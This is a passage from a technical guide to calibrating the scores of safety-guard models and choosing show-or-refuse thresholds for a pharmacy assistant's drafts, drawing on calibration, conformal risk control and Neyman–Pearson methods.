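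Narrower bins reduce this cancellation but add noise. In a bin of 100 drafts that each have a q of 0.98, the observed share differs from 0.98 by about 0.011 on average, so a perfectly calibrated scorer whose bins all looked like this would have an ECE of about 0.011. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, pools its datasets before computing ECE because small samples inflate it. For the pharmacy, it makes sense to use narrow bins only where they matter, with edges at 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995, and to collect enough labels to fill them.

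ECE also doesn't measure whether the scores are useful. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) ranked 21 classifiers on a closely related index. A baseline that always predicts the overall average probability had the best average rank.

### What the Brier score adds

The Brier score, which is the average Brier loss, needs no bins. Let m(s) be the true share of acceptable drafts among those with score s. The score then splits in the same way as the expected loss for a single draft:

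E[(s − m(s))²] + E[m(s)(1 − m(s))].

The first term is the calibration error. The second, the refinement error, is the uncertainty that remains once the score is known, so it falls as discrimination improves. (Estimating the terms separately usually brings the bins back, because nobody knows m(s).)

The two scorers applied to the pharmacy's 100 drafts show why the split is useful. One ranked the drafts perfectly but gave all three bad ones 0.985, and the other gave every draft 0.97.

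| Scorer | Calibration error | Refinement error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranker | 0.0291 | 0 | 0.0291 |
| Constant 0.97 | 0 | 0.0291 | 0.0291 |

Their Brier scores are the same to four decimal places, but recalibration can remove all of the perfect ranker's error and none of the constant scorer's. A correction that uses only the score adds no information about the draft, so it can't reduce the refinement error. If the Brier score falls after recalibration, calibration must have improved. The benchmark *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) therefore ranks recalibration methods by how much they lower the Brier score. It treats ECE only as a diagnostic, since a method can lower ECE while making the predictions worse overall.

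### Confidence is not the probability of acceptability

Many papers compute ECE by comparing a guard's confidence in its verdicts with its accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct. With two classes, confidence is the larger of the acceptability score q and 1 − q, so a draft with q = 0.1 gets a verdict of unacceptable with a confidence of 0.9.

Computing ECE from confidence can hide a consistent bias. Suppose 100 drafts score 0.9 and 80 of them are acceptable, while another 100 score 0.1 and none are acceptable. Both scores are 0.1 too high. But the confidence is 0.9 for all 200 drafts, and 180 of the 200 verdicts are correct, so the ECE is zero. A team that sets a threshold on q should compute ECE from q.

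*Safety-Flag* splits its results by true label, which shows the direction of a model's errors. Llama 3.1 8B flagged too much, with an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. OLMo 2 7B had the lowest overall ECE of the ranked models, 0.127, but it also missed more harmful content than any of the others. The split can't test calibration by itself, because even a perfectly calibrated scorer can have a high ECE on one label. The constant scorer at 0.97, for example, would have a confidence-based ECE of 0.97 on unacceptable drafts alone.

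### Look near the threshold

In the example with 10,000 drafts, suppose the 2,000 drafts scored at 0.99 are acceptable only 97 percent of the time. The ECE rises from zero to 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, which would still look excellent in a published comparison, and the calibration term of the Brier score rises by only 0.00008. But showing one of these drafts now loses half a unit on average, so showing all 2,000 turns a gain of 1,000 units into a loss of 1,000.

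Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, give an identity that explains the difference. They state it for harm probabilities. In terms of acceptability, the share of shown drafts that are acceptable equals

(average score of the shown drafts) + (average of m(s) − s over the shown drafts).

Only calibration errors on the drafts that the system shows affect how many bad answers customers see. In the example, the 9,000 shown drafts have an average score of 0.997, which corresponds to 27 bad answers. The average gap is −0.0044, so customers actually see 67. An ECE over all drafts dilutes this gap by including drafts that the system refuses, and it ignores whether the scores are too high or too low.

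The identity also gives a test of calibration. If a system acts only when the predicted chance of a serious error is below 5 percent, and its scores are calibrated, it should make a serious error at most 5 percent of the times it acts. Messoudi and Mansar ran this test on 47 combinations of model and dataset, covering moderation, safety and document filtering. In 13 of them, no test item had a predicted risk that low. In the other 34, the error rate exceeded 5 percent 23 times, and the average excess across all 34 was 14 percentage points. Chance could explain a few narrow misses, but not an average excess that large.

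The pharmacy can run a similar test on its payoff. It adds up 50s − 49 over the drafts it would show and compares the total with the payoff calculated from the labels. In the example, the predicted payoff is 7,650, but the payoff from the labels is 5,650. Decision calibration, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses the same idea. It requires predicted losses to be accurate only for a specified set of decisions, which is less demanding than requiring calibration at every score. *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (Shen, Vitercik and Wikum, 2025) places it in a wider line of work on calibration for decisions.

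They themselves use a stricter measure, the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap at any score. A bound on this error lets a user treat each score as a range. But if the pharmacy knew only that no score was off by more than 0.02, it could not safely show any draft, because even one scored 0.999 might have a q of 0.979.

A team that expects its costs or base rate to change has to check every threshold it might use. Flores and colleagues compute a single score for this by averaging the cost of decisions over a bounded range of base rates. The score accounts for unequal error costs and excludes accuracy in ranges that no plausible deployment would use.

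Checking calibration near a high threshold takes many labels because bad drafts are rare there. If the team labels 500 drafts that score about 0.99, it should expect 5 bad ones when the true rate of acceptable drafts is 0.99 and 15 when it is 0.97. If it treats 10 or more as a warning, it will raise a false alarm about 3 percent of the time and catch the lower rate about 93 percent of the time. With 100 labels, it would expect 1 or 3 bad drafts, and no cutoff separates those cases reliably.

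### Check each group separately

Scores can be right on average but wrong for an identifiable group of customers. Suppose 99 percent of the 2,000 drafts scored at 0.99 are acceptable, but the rate is 99.5 percent for the 1,600 in English and 97 percent for the 400 in Spanish. The bin looks perfectly calibrated and earns 1,000 overall, but the English drafts earn 1,200 and the Spanish drafts lose 200. Spanish-speaking customers also receive 12 of the 20 bad answers. The team can recalibrate Spanish drafts separately, or refuse Spanish drafts at this score until it has a better scorer.

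It is sensible to group outputs first by topic, language and the model that wrote the draft. Liu and colleagues divided one set of jailbreak attacks by source model and found that the ECE of WildGuard, an open guard model, ranged from 9.2 percent on Qwen's responses to 37.3 percent on Koala's. Each of these two groups had only about 60 responses across 15 bins, so some of the difference is probably noise.

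Their study also suggests grouping drafts by whether the user's request was harmful. They replaced each response with a blank space and asked three generations of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, whether the response was safe. The average probability of "safe" was 62 to 63 percent after safe prompts and 16 to 29 percent after unsafe ones. A scorer with this bias would score refusals of harmful requests too low.

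Multicalibration means calibration within many overlapping groups at once. Verifying it for 30 combinations of topic and language, at 500 labels each, would take 15,000 labels for a single score range. The team will have to choose which groups to check, and those where mistakes are dangerous should come first.

### How well calibrated guard models are

Liu and colleagues provided the main early evidence on guard-model calibration in 2024, when they tested nine models on twelve datasets. They grouped predictions into 15 bins by confidence to compute expected calibration error (ECE). WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4 percent, and MD-Judge the lowest on responses, at 11.4 percent. On one of the prompt sets, WildGuard and two of the Llama Guard models made most of their predictions with confidence above 90 percent.

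The prompt averages make some guards look better calibrated than they are. Two of the seven prompt datasets contain only unsafe items, so a guard that confidently calls everything unsafe looks well calibrated on both. Without those two, WildGuard's average calibration error rises from 14.4 to 18.1 percent, and one of Nvidia's Aegis guards has the lowest average, at 15.5 percent.

On adversarial prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8 percent and an ECE of 34.9 percent. Liu and colleagues take this as a warning that accurate guards can have unreliable probabilities. WildGuard was probably underconfident on many of these prompts. An F1 of 92.8 percent means that at most 13.4 percent of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate. If both figures describe the same predictions, underconfidence must account for the rest of the ECE.

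Newer scorers are better calibrated on only some datasets. Messoudi and Mansar tested Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team, alongside "System One" models. These return a probability instead of text, and their makers advertise them as calibrated. Jev, from Typesafe AI, was the first, and GPT-6-Luna is an OpenAI model with a similar interface. The table gives the ECE for three sets of prompts. The last row is a simple logistic regression that they fitted to 2,000 labelled examples from each dataset, using another model's embeddings (numerical summaries of the text) as input.

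| Scorer | WildGuardMix | Aegis | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.085 | 0.277 | 0.474 |
| Jev | 0.034 | 0.183 | 0.185 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.103 | 0.297 | 0.262 |
| Logistic regression | 0.042 | 0.037 | 0.087 |

Qwen3Guard's result on prompt injections (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions) resembles the perfect ranker's. Its AUC was 0.968, but its harm probabilities were far too low. A filter that admitted every prompt with a harm probability below 0.15 would have let in all the harmless prompts, but 47.8 percent of the admitted prompts would have been injections. Half the prompts in the dataset were injections, so the filter would have been hardly better than none. The guard was trained on labels for unsafe content rather than injections, which may explain much of the gap.

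Other recent results fit the same pattern. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an average ECE of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard is better calibrated, but its formula assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so the pharmacy would still need to correct its scores for the base rate. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains guards to be robust to changes of wording and reports that this cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35 to 40 percent. Afterwards, Llama Guard 3 8B still had an ECE of about 0.23 on BeaverTails. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains separate models to predict whether a guard's verdict is right. Their ranking remained good on 13 unseen datasets, but the best average ECE was 0.206.

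A guard's advertised calibration therefore doesn't reliably predict its calibration on a company's own traffic. Labels from that traffic matter more than the choice of guard, since the logistic regression had a lower ECE than Qwen3Guard on all three datasets and than Jev on two. Most of these tests used prompts, so there is less evidence about scoring responses.

### Four ways to recalibrate

Recalibration leaves the scorer alone and fits a function from its scores to better ones. Let z be the log-odds of the original score.

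| Method | What it fits | Labels needed | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number T, which divides z | Fewest | None |
| Platt scaling | A slope a and a shift b, giving az + b | More, including enough bad drafts | None if a is positive |
| Isotonic regression | A step function that never falls | Many, especially near the threshold | Creates ties but never reverses an order |
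| Venn–Abers prediction | Two isotonic fits for each new draft | Many, but shows where they are too few | Can create ties |

Temperature scaling fits T by minimising log loss on the held-out labels. A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5. With T = 2, a score of 0.999 becomes 0.969, and only raw scores of about 0.9996 or more stay above the pharmacy's threshold. No value of T changes a score of 0.5, so if 80 percent of the drafts with that score are acceptable, temperature scaling cannot correct the error.

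Platt scaling can make that correction because it shifts the log-odds as well as scaling them. Its slope a is the inverse of the temperature, a = 1/T, and the base-rate correction is the special case with a slope of 1. A fitted slope below 1 means the original scores were too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they weren't extreme enough.

How precisely the team can estimate the shift depends mostly on how many uncertain and bad drafts the sample contains. With scores like those in the five-row example and 100 random labels, the standard error of b is about 0.8, even if the slope is already known. A corrected score of 0.98 could easily correspond to a q anywhere from 0.956 to 0.991. With 10,000 labels, the range narrows to 0.978 to 0.982. Labelling extra drafts from the uncertain score ranges and reweighting them takes less work than labelling thousands at random.

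Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of acceptability. It goes through the drafts in order of score and, wherever the share of acceptable ones falls, merges neighbouring drafts and assigns them their average. It can fit shapes that a slope and a shift can't. But if the 50 highest-scoring held-out drafts are all acceptable, it returns exactly 1 for that range, even though 50 acceptable drafts in a row are also compatible with a q of 0.95, at which the pharmacy should refuse.

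Venn–Abers prediction shows this uncertainty by fitting isotonic regression twice for each new draft, once with the draft added as unacceptable and once with it added as acceptable. In the same example, a new draft at the top of the range gets 50/51, about 0.980, from the first fit and 1 from the second. A standard formula merges the two into 0.981. One of the two fitted values is guaranteed to be calibrated, provided the new draft comes from the same population as the held-out ones. A wide gap between them means the team has too few labels at that score.

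Coarse scores limit all four methods. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), which uses Jev to extract facts from police crash reports, proves that a model with a coarse scale can't be calibrated for rare events unless it gives enough cases a probability of exactly zero. Suppose a scorer reports the probability of harm in steps of 0.05 and never reports zero. Its average will be at least 0.05, but only 2.87 percent of the pharmacy's drafts are bad. Recalibration can correct the average, but it can't separate drafts with a 0.99 probability of being acceptable from those with a 0.999 probability if the scorer gave both the same score.

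### When recalibration helps and when it does damage

Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied them to every dataset. On responses, the average ECE fell by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points for eight of the nine guards, but rose from 11.4 to 14.5 percent for MD-Judge, which hadn't been overconfident. Fitting the temperature on labels from the population being scored worked better. On WildGuardMix responses, Llama Guard 3's ECE rose from 11.1 to 13.0 percent with the XSTest temperature, but fell to 8.6 percent with one fitted on 100 examples from WildGuardMix. Na used a single temperature to reduce ECE from 4.3 to 1.5 percent for a guard that gives only a label.

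Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It measures the guard's probabilities for a blank input, treats any preference for one label as bias, and divides it out. They call the method impressively effective for prompts. It lowered the ECE averaged over all seven prompt datasets for five of six guards, but for only two of the six when the two datasets that contain only unsafe items are excluded.

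WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5 percent chance of being safe, so the correction multiplied the odds of "unsafe" by 199 for every prompt. This brought its ECE close to zero on the two all-unsafe datasets but raised it from 33.8 to 58.7 percent on OpenAI's moderation data. A blank prompt is safe, so a guard's confidence about it isn't good evidence of bias. The pharmacy would do better to label 100 drafts than to use this correction.

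Standard recalibration methods can make a classifier's probabilities worse even when labels are available. In Manokhin and Grønhaug's benchmark, which covers tabular data such as customer records, Platt scaling lowered log loss in only 49.8 percent of cases, and isotonic regression slightly increased it on average. Several of the strongest models ranked better without recalibration. Venn–Abers prediction reduced log loss the most, by 14 percent on average. But the calibrated versions also trained on less data, because the labels for recalibration came out of the training set. Manokhin and Grønhaug acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of recalibration from that of the smaller training set.

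Berta and colleagues avoid this problem by recalibrating the stored predictions of trained models, in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data. They still find that recalibration can do harm, depending on how it is done. Platt scaling made classical tabular models worse when applied to probabilities, as scikit-learn's implementation can do, but it was among the three best methods for two-class problems when applied to log-odds. Methods that sort scores into bins also did harm, and a smoothed version of isotonic regression beat the ordinary one.

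Scores near the pharmacy's threshold show the problem with using probabilities as inputs to Platt scaling. The scores 0.99 and 0.999 are 2.3 apart in log-odds but only 0.009 apart as probabilities. Preserving that log-odds gap would require a slope of about 257, which would put 0.50 and 0.90 about 103 apart in log-odds instead of 2.2. Platt scaling on probabilities therefore can't leave well-calibrated scores unchanged, but on log-odds it can, with a slope of 1 and a shift of 0. This may also explain some of Manokhin and Grønhaug's results, if their version used probabilities.

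The two benchmarks disagree about Venn–Abers prediction. In Berta and colleagues' tests, it hardly improved on the original tabular models. Berta and colleagues counted how often each method beat the others on Brier score, while Manokhin and Grønhaug averaged the changes in log loss, so a few very large improvements to poor models could produce a high average. Neither benchmark includes language models, so their rankings may not carry over to guards.

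For a scorer like the pharmacy's, Platt scaling on log-odds is a reasonable first choice, with temperature scaling as the fallback when labels are scarce. Isotonic regression and Venn–Abers prediction are worth trying once the team has hundreds of labels close to the threshold. The team should compare the candidates, always including the uncorrected scores, on the second held-out set by Brier score and by the payoff from the drafts each would show at a threshold of 0.98. The chosen correction applies only to drafts like the ones used to fit it, so the team should check it again if the traffic or the language model changes, or if a rule starts picking the highest-scoring of several drafts.

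## Set the threshold for showing or refusing

With calibrated scores, the pharmacy still has to choose the threshold τ. It can calculate τ from the costs of errors, find the τ that keeps one error rate under a limit, or pick the τ that does best on a benchmark measure such as F1. The table shows four thresholds applied to the 10,000 drafts from the earlier example.

| τ | Unacceptable drafts shown | Payoff | Share of unacceptable drafts that the system shows | Share of shown drafts that are unacceptable | Share of acceptable drafts that the system refuses |
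|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 197 | 50 | 68.6% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 97 | 4,850 | 33.8% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 0.98 | 27 | 7,650 | 9.4% | 0.3% | 7.6% |
| 0.995 | 7 | 6,650 | 2.4% | 0.1% | 28.0% |

At τ = 0.98, 27 unacceptable drafts reach customers. That is 9.4 percent of the 287 unacceptable drafts but only 0.3 percent of the 9,000 drafts shown. A claim that a filter "lets through less than 1 percent" could refer to either share, so anyone who sets or reads a limit has to know which denominator it uses.

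### Start from the costs

A rough estimate of the harm a bad answer does is often enough to calculate τ, despite the common objection that nobody knows the true figure. In the example, every threshold above 0.90 and up to 0.99 leads to the same decisions, so the pharmacy only has to know that a bad answer does between 9 and 99 times as much harm as a needless refusal. A scorer with finer scores needs a closer estimate, but small errors in it still matter little, because showing a draft that scores near the right threshold is about as good as refusing.

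Flores and colleagues write the rule with a separate value for each of the four outcomes, which helps when refusing a bad draft has value. Suppose the pharmacy values such a refusal at 10 because it prompts the customer to phone the shop. Refusing a bad draft is then 59 units better than showing it, while showing a good draft is still 1 unit better than refusing it. The threshold rises to 59/60, about 0.983.

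A single threshold does worse than separate ones when the damage from a bad answer differs by topic. Suppose 9,000 of the drafts answer ordinary questions, where a bad answer does 4 units of damage, and 1,000 answer questions about doses, where it does 454. The average damage is still 49, and both groups have the same mix of scores. With one threshold of 0.98, the pharmacy's total is still 7,650, but that includes a loss of about 330 on the dosing questions. Separate thresholds would be 4/5 = 0.8 for ordinary questions and 454/455, about 0.998, for doses. The system would then also show ordinary drafts scored 0.90 and refuse dosing drafts scored 0.99, raising the total to 8,675.

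The damage from a bad answer and the value of a good one can also differ by user. If the user is a pharmacist who checks every answer, a bad one might do only 9 units of damage, which gives a threshold of 0.9. A customer who can't reach anyone at night may get five times the usual value from a good answer, which lowers the threshold from 0.98 to 49/54, about 0.91. A higher rate of bad drafts in some group of users doesn't justify raising that group's threshold. If the scorer is calibrated for the group, the higher rate has already lowered q, and raising τ as well would count it twice.

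An existing threshold τ implies that one bad output is as bad as τ/(1 − τ) needless refusals. For a filter that blocks at a harm probability of t, the ratio is (1 − t)/t. If the scores aren't calibrated, the team can estimate the ratio by labeling drafts that score close to the threshold. If 380 out of 400 such drafts are acceptable, the operator is treating one bad output as being as bad as 19 needless refusals, whatever number is in the settings. The sample has to come from near the threshold, because drafts that score well above it are more often acceptable and would inflate the ratio. Among all drafts shown at τ = 0.98, there are 332 acceptable ones for each unacceptable one, while the threshold implies a ratio of 49.

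### Set a limit on one kind of error

Sometimes a regulator or a contract sets a limit on an error rate but doesn't specify the costs of errors. The Neyman–Pearson approach, from hypothesis testing, keeps one error rate below a limit α and minimizes the other. If the system may show at most 10 percent of the unacceptable drafts, the pharmacy can use a threshold of 0.98 and earn 7,650. If the limit is 5 percent, it has to use 0.995 and earns 1,000 less.

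Průša and Franc prove in *Constrained Binary Decision Making* that the best rule under such limits compares a single score with a threshold. For the pharmacy's show-or-refuse decision, that score ranks drafts in the same order as q. A limit and a pair of costs therefore lead to the same kind of rule, and only the threshold differs.

The limit can also apply to needless refusals. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security detector for language models, allows false alarms on at most 1 percent of harmless inputs and maximises F1 within that limit. The same limit would work badly for the pharmacy. At a threshold of 0.9, the system would refuse 1.1 percent of acceptable drafts, which is over the limit. The threshold would have to be 0.5, which would let through 197 bad answers and give a payoff of 50. Průša and Franc's rule allows a random choice for drafts that score exactly at the threshold,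 so the system could refuse 87 percent of the drafts scored 0.50 and stay within the limit. The payoff would still be only about 4,230.

A 2 percent limit on the share of shown outputs that are unacceptable can be much looser than a threshold of 0.98, because the threshold holds each draft to a 2 percent risk while the limit applies only to the average. The 7,000 drafts at 0.999 lower the average so much that the system could show everything down to 0.50 and still comply, at 1.99 percent. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) show in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* that a threshold of 1 − α keeps the average risk below α if the scores are ideally calibrated. They add that real scores are far from this ideal, so the threshold has to come from labelled data.

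A change in the base rate also affects rules based on limits and rules based on costs differently. Suppose unacceptable drafts become twice as common but otherwise look the same. The old cutoff still shows 9.4 percent of them, so a limit on that rate gives no reason to change it. But the share of shown drafts that are unacceptable doubles, from 0.3 to 0.6 percent. Drafts that had a q of 0.99 now have a q of 0.9796, just below 0.98, so a rule based on costs would start refusing them.

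*Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018), a paper on text classification, treats the stability of the Neyman–Pearson threshold as an advantage. In its example, the controlled error rate stays at 5 percent when the other class becomes twice as common, but reaches 25.7 percent under a rule that minimises total errors. That stability is useful for someone who has to comply with a fixed limit, but it would leave the pharmacy's threshold unchanged even if bad answers became twice as common.

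### The costs hidden in F1

Many developers choose the threshold with the highest F1 on a test set. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that when scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the highest achievable F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, that threshold can't exceed 0.5.

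If "acceptable" is the positive class, the best F1 for the pharmacy's drafts is 0.989, so τ is half of that, or about 0.495. This threshold treats a bad answer as slightly less serious than a needless refusal. With it, the pharmacy earns 50.

Guard developers usually make "harmful" the positive class, which gives a different answer from the same scores. The best F1 is then 0.647, and the system blocks drafts with a harm probability of at least 0.32. In terms of acceptability, τ is 0.68, and the pharmacy earns 4,850. The implied cost ratio is

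(2 − F) / F,

where F is the best F1. Here it is about 2.1. It falls as the scorer improves, to 1.2 for an F1 of 0.9, although a bad answer does just as much damage when the scorer is good. To reach the pharmacy's ratio of 49, the best F1 would have to be 0.04.

The threshold also depends on the rest of the traffic. Suppose the pharmacy receives ten times as many drafts scored 0.10, perhaps because of a wave of abusive requests. These drafts are easy to recognise as harmful, so the best F1 rises to 0.87 and the blocking threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.44. A draft with a 40 percent chance of being harmful, which would have been blocked before, now gets through. Lipton and colleagues also show that if a scorer gives every item the same score, labelling everything positive gives the highest expected F1. The assistant would then show every draft or refuse every draft, depending on which class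 the developer had called positive.

Their theorem provides a check on calibration. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, F1 for two guards peaked at a harm-probability threshold of about 0.1. With calibrated scores, F1 would peak there only if its maximum were about 0.2, so if a guard's F1 is much higher at that threshold, its harm probabilities are probably too low.

Other measures imply different costs. Accuracy counts both errors equally, so its best threshold is 0.5. Balanced accuracy averages accuracy on acceptable drafts with accuracy on unacceptable ones, so its best threshold is the base rate of acceptable drafts. For the pharmacy that is 0.9713, which implies a cost ratio of 34. Balanced accuracy leads to the best decisions in this example, but only because the odds of an acceptable draft happen to be fairly close to the pharmacy's actual cost ratio. These measures are reasonable for comparing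 scorers in a paper, but a team with even a rough idea of its costs should use those costs to set the threshold.

### What it takes to guarantee a limit

A threshold that meets an error limit on labelled data may not meet it on new data. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 examples each. For each dataset, they chose the loosest threshold with a measured error rate of at most 5 percent. The true error rate was within the limit only about half the time, because when the measured rate is right at the limit, the true rate is about as likely to be above it as below. Cross-validation did no better.

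Their remedy uses the scores of n unacceptable examples not used in training. It ranks the scores and, for each possible cutoff, calculates an upper bound on the probability that the true error rate exceeds α. It then picks the lowest cutoff whose bound is at most δ. With 287 unacceptable drafts, α = 10 percent and δ = 5 percent, at most 20 drafts may score above the cutoff. At τ = 0.98, 27 of them do, so the pharmacy has to raise the cutoff to 0.995.

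Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee and is less strict. It needs a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises when the threshold rises, such as 1 if the system shows an unacceptable draft and 0 otherwise. The procedure is short:

1. For each candidate threshold, add up the losses on the n labelled drafts.
2. Add 1, as if the next draft were a failure, and divide by n + 1.
3. Use the lowest threshold for which the result is at most α.

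For the 287 unacceptable drafts, τ = 0.98 gives 28/288, or 9.7 percent, which meets the 10 percent limit. This guarantee holds on average over random draws of the labelled drafts and the next draft, so a team with a lucky sample may still choose a threshold that breaks the limit. Tong and colleagues' method keeps the probability of that at or below δ. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) suggests accepting the drawbacks of this stronger guarantee when a single violation would have serious consequences and there are enough labels.

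The denominator also matters when setting a limit on harmful actions. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate mobile phones, and says a limit of 0.01 ensures that at most 1 percent of autonomous actions are harmful on average. But its formula divides the number of harmful actions the agent carries out by the number of all actions it proposes. If the agent carries out only a tenth of its proposals, up to 10 percent of the actions it carries out could be harmful within the same limit.

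Raising the threshold can increase the share of shown outputs that are unacceptable, so limiting that share needs another method. If 2 of 100 shown outputs are unacceptable and a higher threshold removes 20 acceptable ones, the share rises from 2 to 2.5 percent. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, notes that the original guarantee can fail arbitrarily badly in such cases. He proves a looser guarantee, with a margin that depends on how many places the chosen threshold moves in the ranking of scores when one labelled example is removed. If the largest such move averages five places and there are 10,000 labelled examples, the margin is about 0.1 percentage points, which is small relative to a 10 percent limit but large relative to a 0.3 percent limit.

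Learn then Test handles such a share directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the labels, starting with the strictest.
2. For each one, count the shown drafts and the failures among them. Calculate the p-value, which is the probability of so few failures if the true share were exactly α.
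3. Accept the threshold if the p-value is at most δ, then test the next one. Stop at the first that fails.

The probability that every accepted threshold meets the limit is at least 1 − δ, so the pharmacy can use the same labels to choose the one with the highest payoff. Suppose it wants at most 0.5 percent of shown drafts to be unacceptable, with δ = 5 percent.

| τ | Failures with 10,000 labels | p-value | Failures with 1,000 labels | p-value |
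|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 7 of 7,000 | below 0.001 | 1 of 700 | 0.14 |
| 0.98 | 27 of 9,000 | 0.003 | 3 of 900 | not tested |
| 0.90 | 97 of 9,700 | about 1 | 10 of 970 | not tested |

With 10,000 labels the procedure accepts 0.995 and 0.98. With 1,000 it accepts nothing, although both thresholds do meet the limit.

The p-values here use exact binomial probabilities, which require far less data than cruder bounds. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a standard bound that adds √(log(2/δ)/(2m)) to the measured risk, where m is the number of labelled outputs that pass the threshold. To certify a risk of at most 0.5 percent, the pharmacy would need about 74,000 shown drafts without a failure using that bound, compared with 598 using the binomial calculation.

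### When the guarantee fails

None of these methods requires calibrated scores. *ConformalGuard* (2026) points out that recalibration alone doesn't guarantee an error rate at any given threshold. But a guaranteed error rate doesn't make a scorer useful, since a system can meet any limit on bad outputs by refusing everything.

Conformal risk control requires exchangeability, which means that the labelled drafts and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states this as a condition of the theorem. Learn then Test makes the slightly stronger assumption that the drafts are independent and come from the same distribution. A new language model breaks both assumptions, and so do users who reword their questions after a refusal. Several drafts from one conversation are not independent, so 10,000 drafts from 2,000 conversations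 carry less information than 10,000 drafts from separate conversations. *CORA* keeps each sequence of actions together when splitting its data, where possible.

Like calibration, the guarantee can hold overall and fail for dosing questions, unless the team runs the procedure separately on those.

Wrong labels also distort the measured error rate. If 5 percent of labels are flipped at random, most of the drafts labelled unacceptable are actually acceptable ones with high scores. At τ = 0.995, the system would appear to show 47 percent of unacceptable drafts when it really shows 2.4 percent, so it would fail a 10 percent limit. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) adapts Tong and colleagues' method to correct for label noise, which allows a looser threshold. The adapted method's guarantee is only approximate, but it becomes more accurate with more data.

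### How many labels a low limit needs

Even with perfect labels, rare failures are hard to rule out. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this equals 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 1,000 shown outputs contain no failures, we can therefore claim only that the failure rate is below 0.3 percent. To claim that it is below 0.1 percent, we need about 3,000 outputs without a failure. If the true rate is exactly 0.1 percent, as it is for the pharmacy at τ = 0.995, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 outputs is only 5 percent. Any failure raises the bound. With three failures, it is about 7.8/n, or 0.8 percent for 1,000 outputs.

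When the limit is on the share of unacceptable drafts that the system shows, n counts only unacceptable drafts. *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* (2019) gives the minimum n for Tong and colleagues' method as log δ / log(1 − α). With δ = 5 percent, a 5 percent limit needs at least 59 unacceptable drafts and a 1 percent limit needs 299. The pharmacy would have to label about 2,100 random drafts to find 59, and about 10,400 to find 299. With the minimum sample, the cutoff is the highest score among the unacceptable drafts, so one good draft mislabelled as unacceptable could make the system refuse nearly everything.

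### How deployed systems set thresholds

Commercial services often provide a decision as well as a score. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists an overall yes-or-no flag and a flag for each category of harm alongside the category scores. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide advises developers to start with the overall flag and then use the categories and scores for logging, routing or human review. A developer who relies on the flag therefore accepts OpenAI's thresholds and the resulting balance between flagging acceptable outputs and missing harmful ones. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complains that the API doesn't reveal these thresholds and guesses that the company tuned them by hand. A developer can still check the balance by labelling borderline outputs from its own product.

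Sources disagree about what OpenAI's moderation scores mean. OpenAI calls them the model's confidence, and an answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site in May 2024 warned developers not to interpret them as probabilities. *OpenAI Moderation*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation for software that wraps the service, calls them calibrated probabilities. That software rejects content if OpenAI flags it or if the highest category score exceeds a threshold. Even if every score were calibrated, the highest one would not be the probability that the content violates at least one category. If 13 categories each had an independent 10 percent chance of a violation, the highest score would be 0.1, but the chance of at least one violation would be about 75 percent.

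Sightengine's *What do the confidence scores returned by the API mean?* defines an image score as the model's confidence and a text score as how likely it is that someone would find the text problematic. The text score sounds closer to a share of raters than to the probability that the text breaks a particular policy. Sightengine leaves customers to set a threshold for each class.

The false-refusal rates in recent papers are often targets set on test data, so they are a poor guide to refusals in live use. *Gate AI* and Na both use 1 percent, and *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), which trains a small model to decide when to offer a user help, limits false alarms to 2 percent. *Gate AI* bases its choice on operators' reports that people start to ignore or bypass the detector above roughly 1 percent. The burden of false alarms also depends on volume. In an example from *ConformalGuard*,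 a phishing filter with a 1 percent false-positive rate sends analysts 500 legitimate emails a day.

A threshold chosen to meet such a target works only for the scorer that produced the scores. Across the six models in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, the threshold that met the 2 percent limit varied by more than a factor of three, and using another model's threshold lowered one model's F1 by 28 points. The threshold that meets the target can also differ between kinds of input, so *Gate AI* finds it for each data source and reports the spread. If the spread is wide, a single threshold refuses too much from some sources and too little from others, even when the overall rate is on target.

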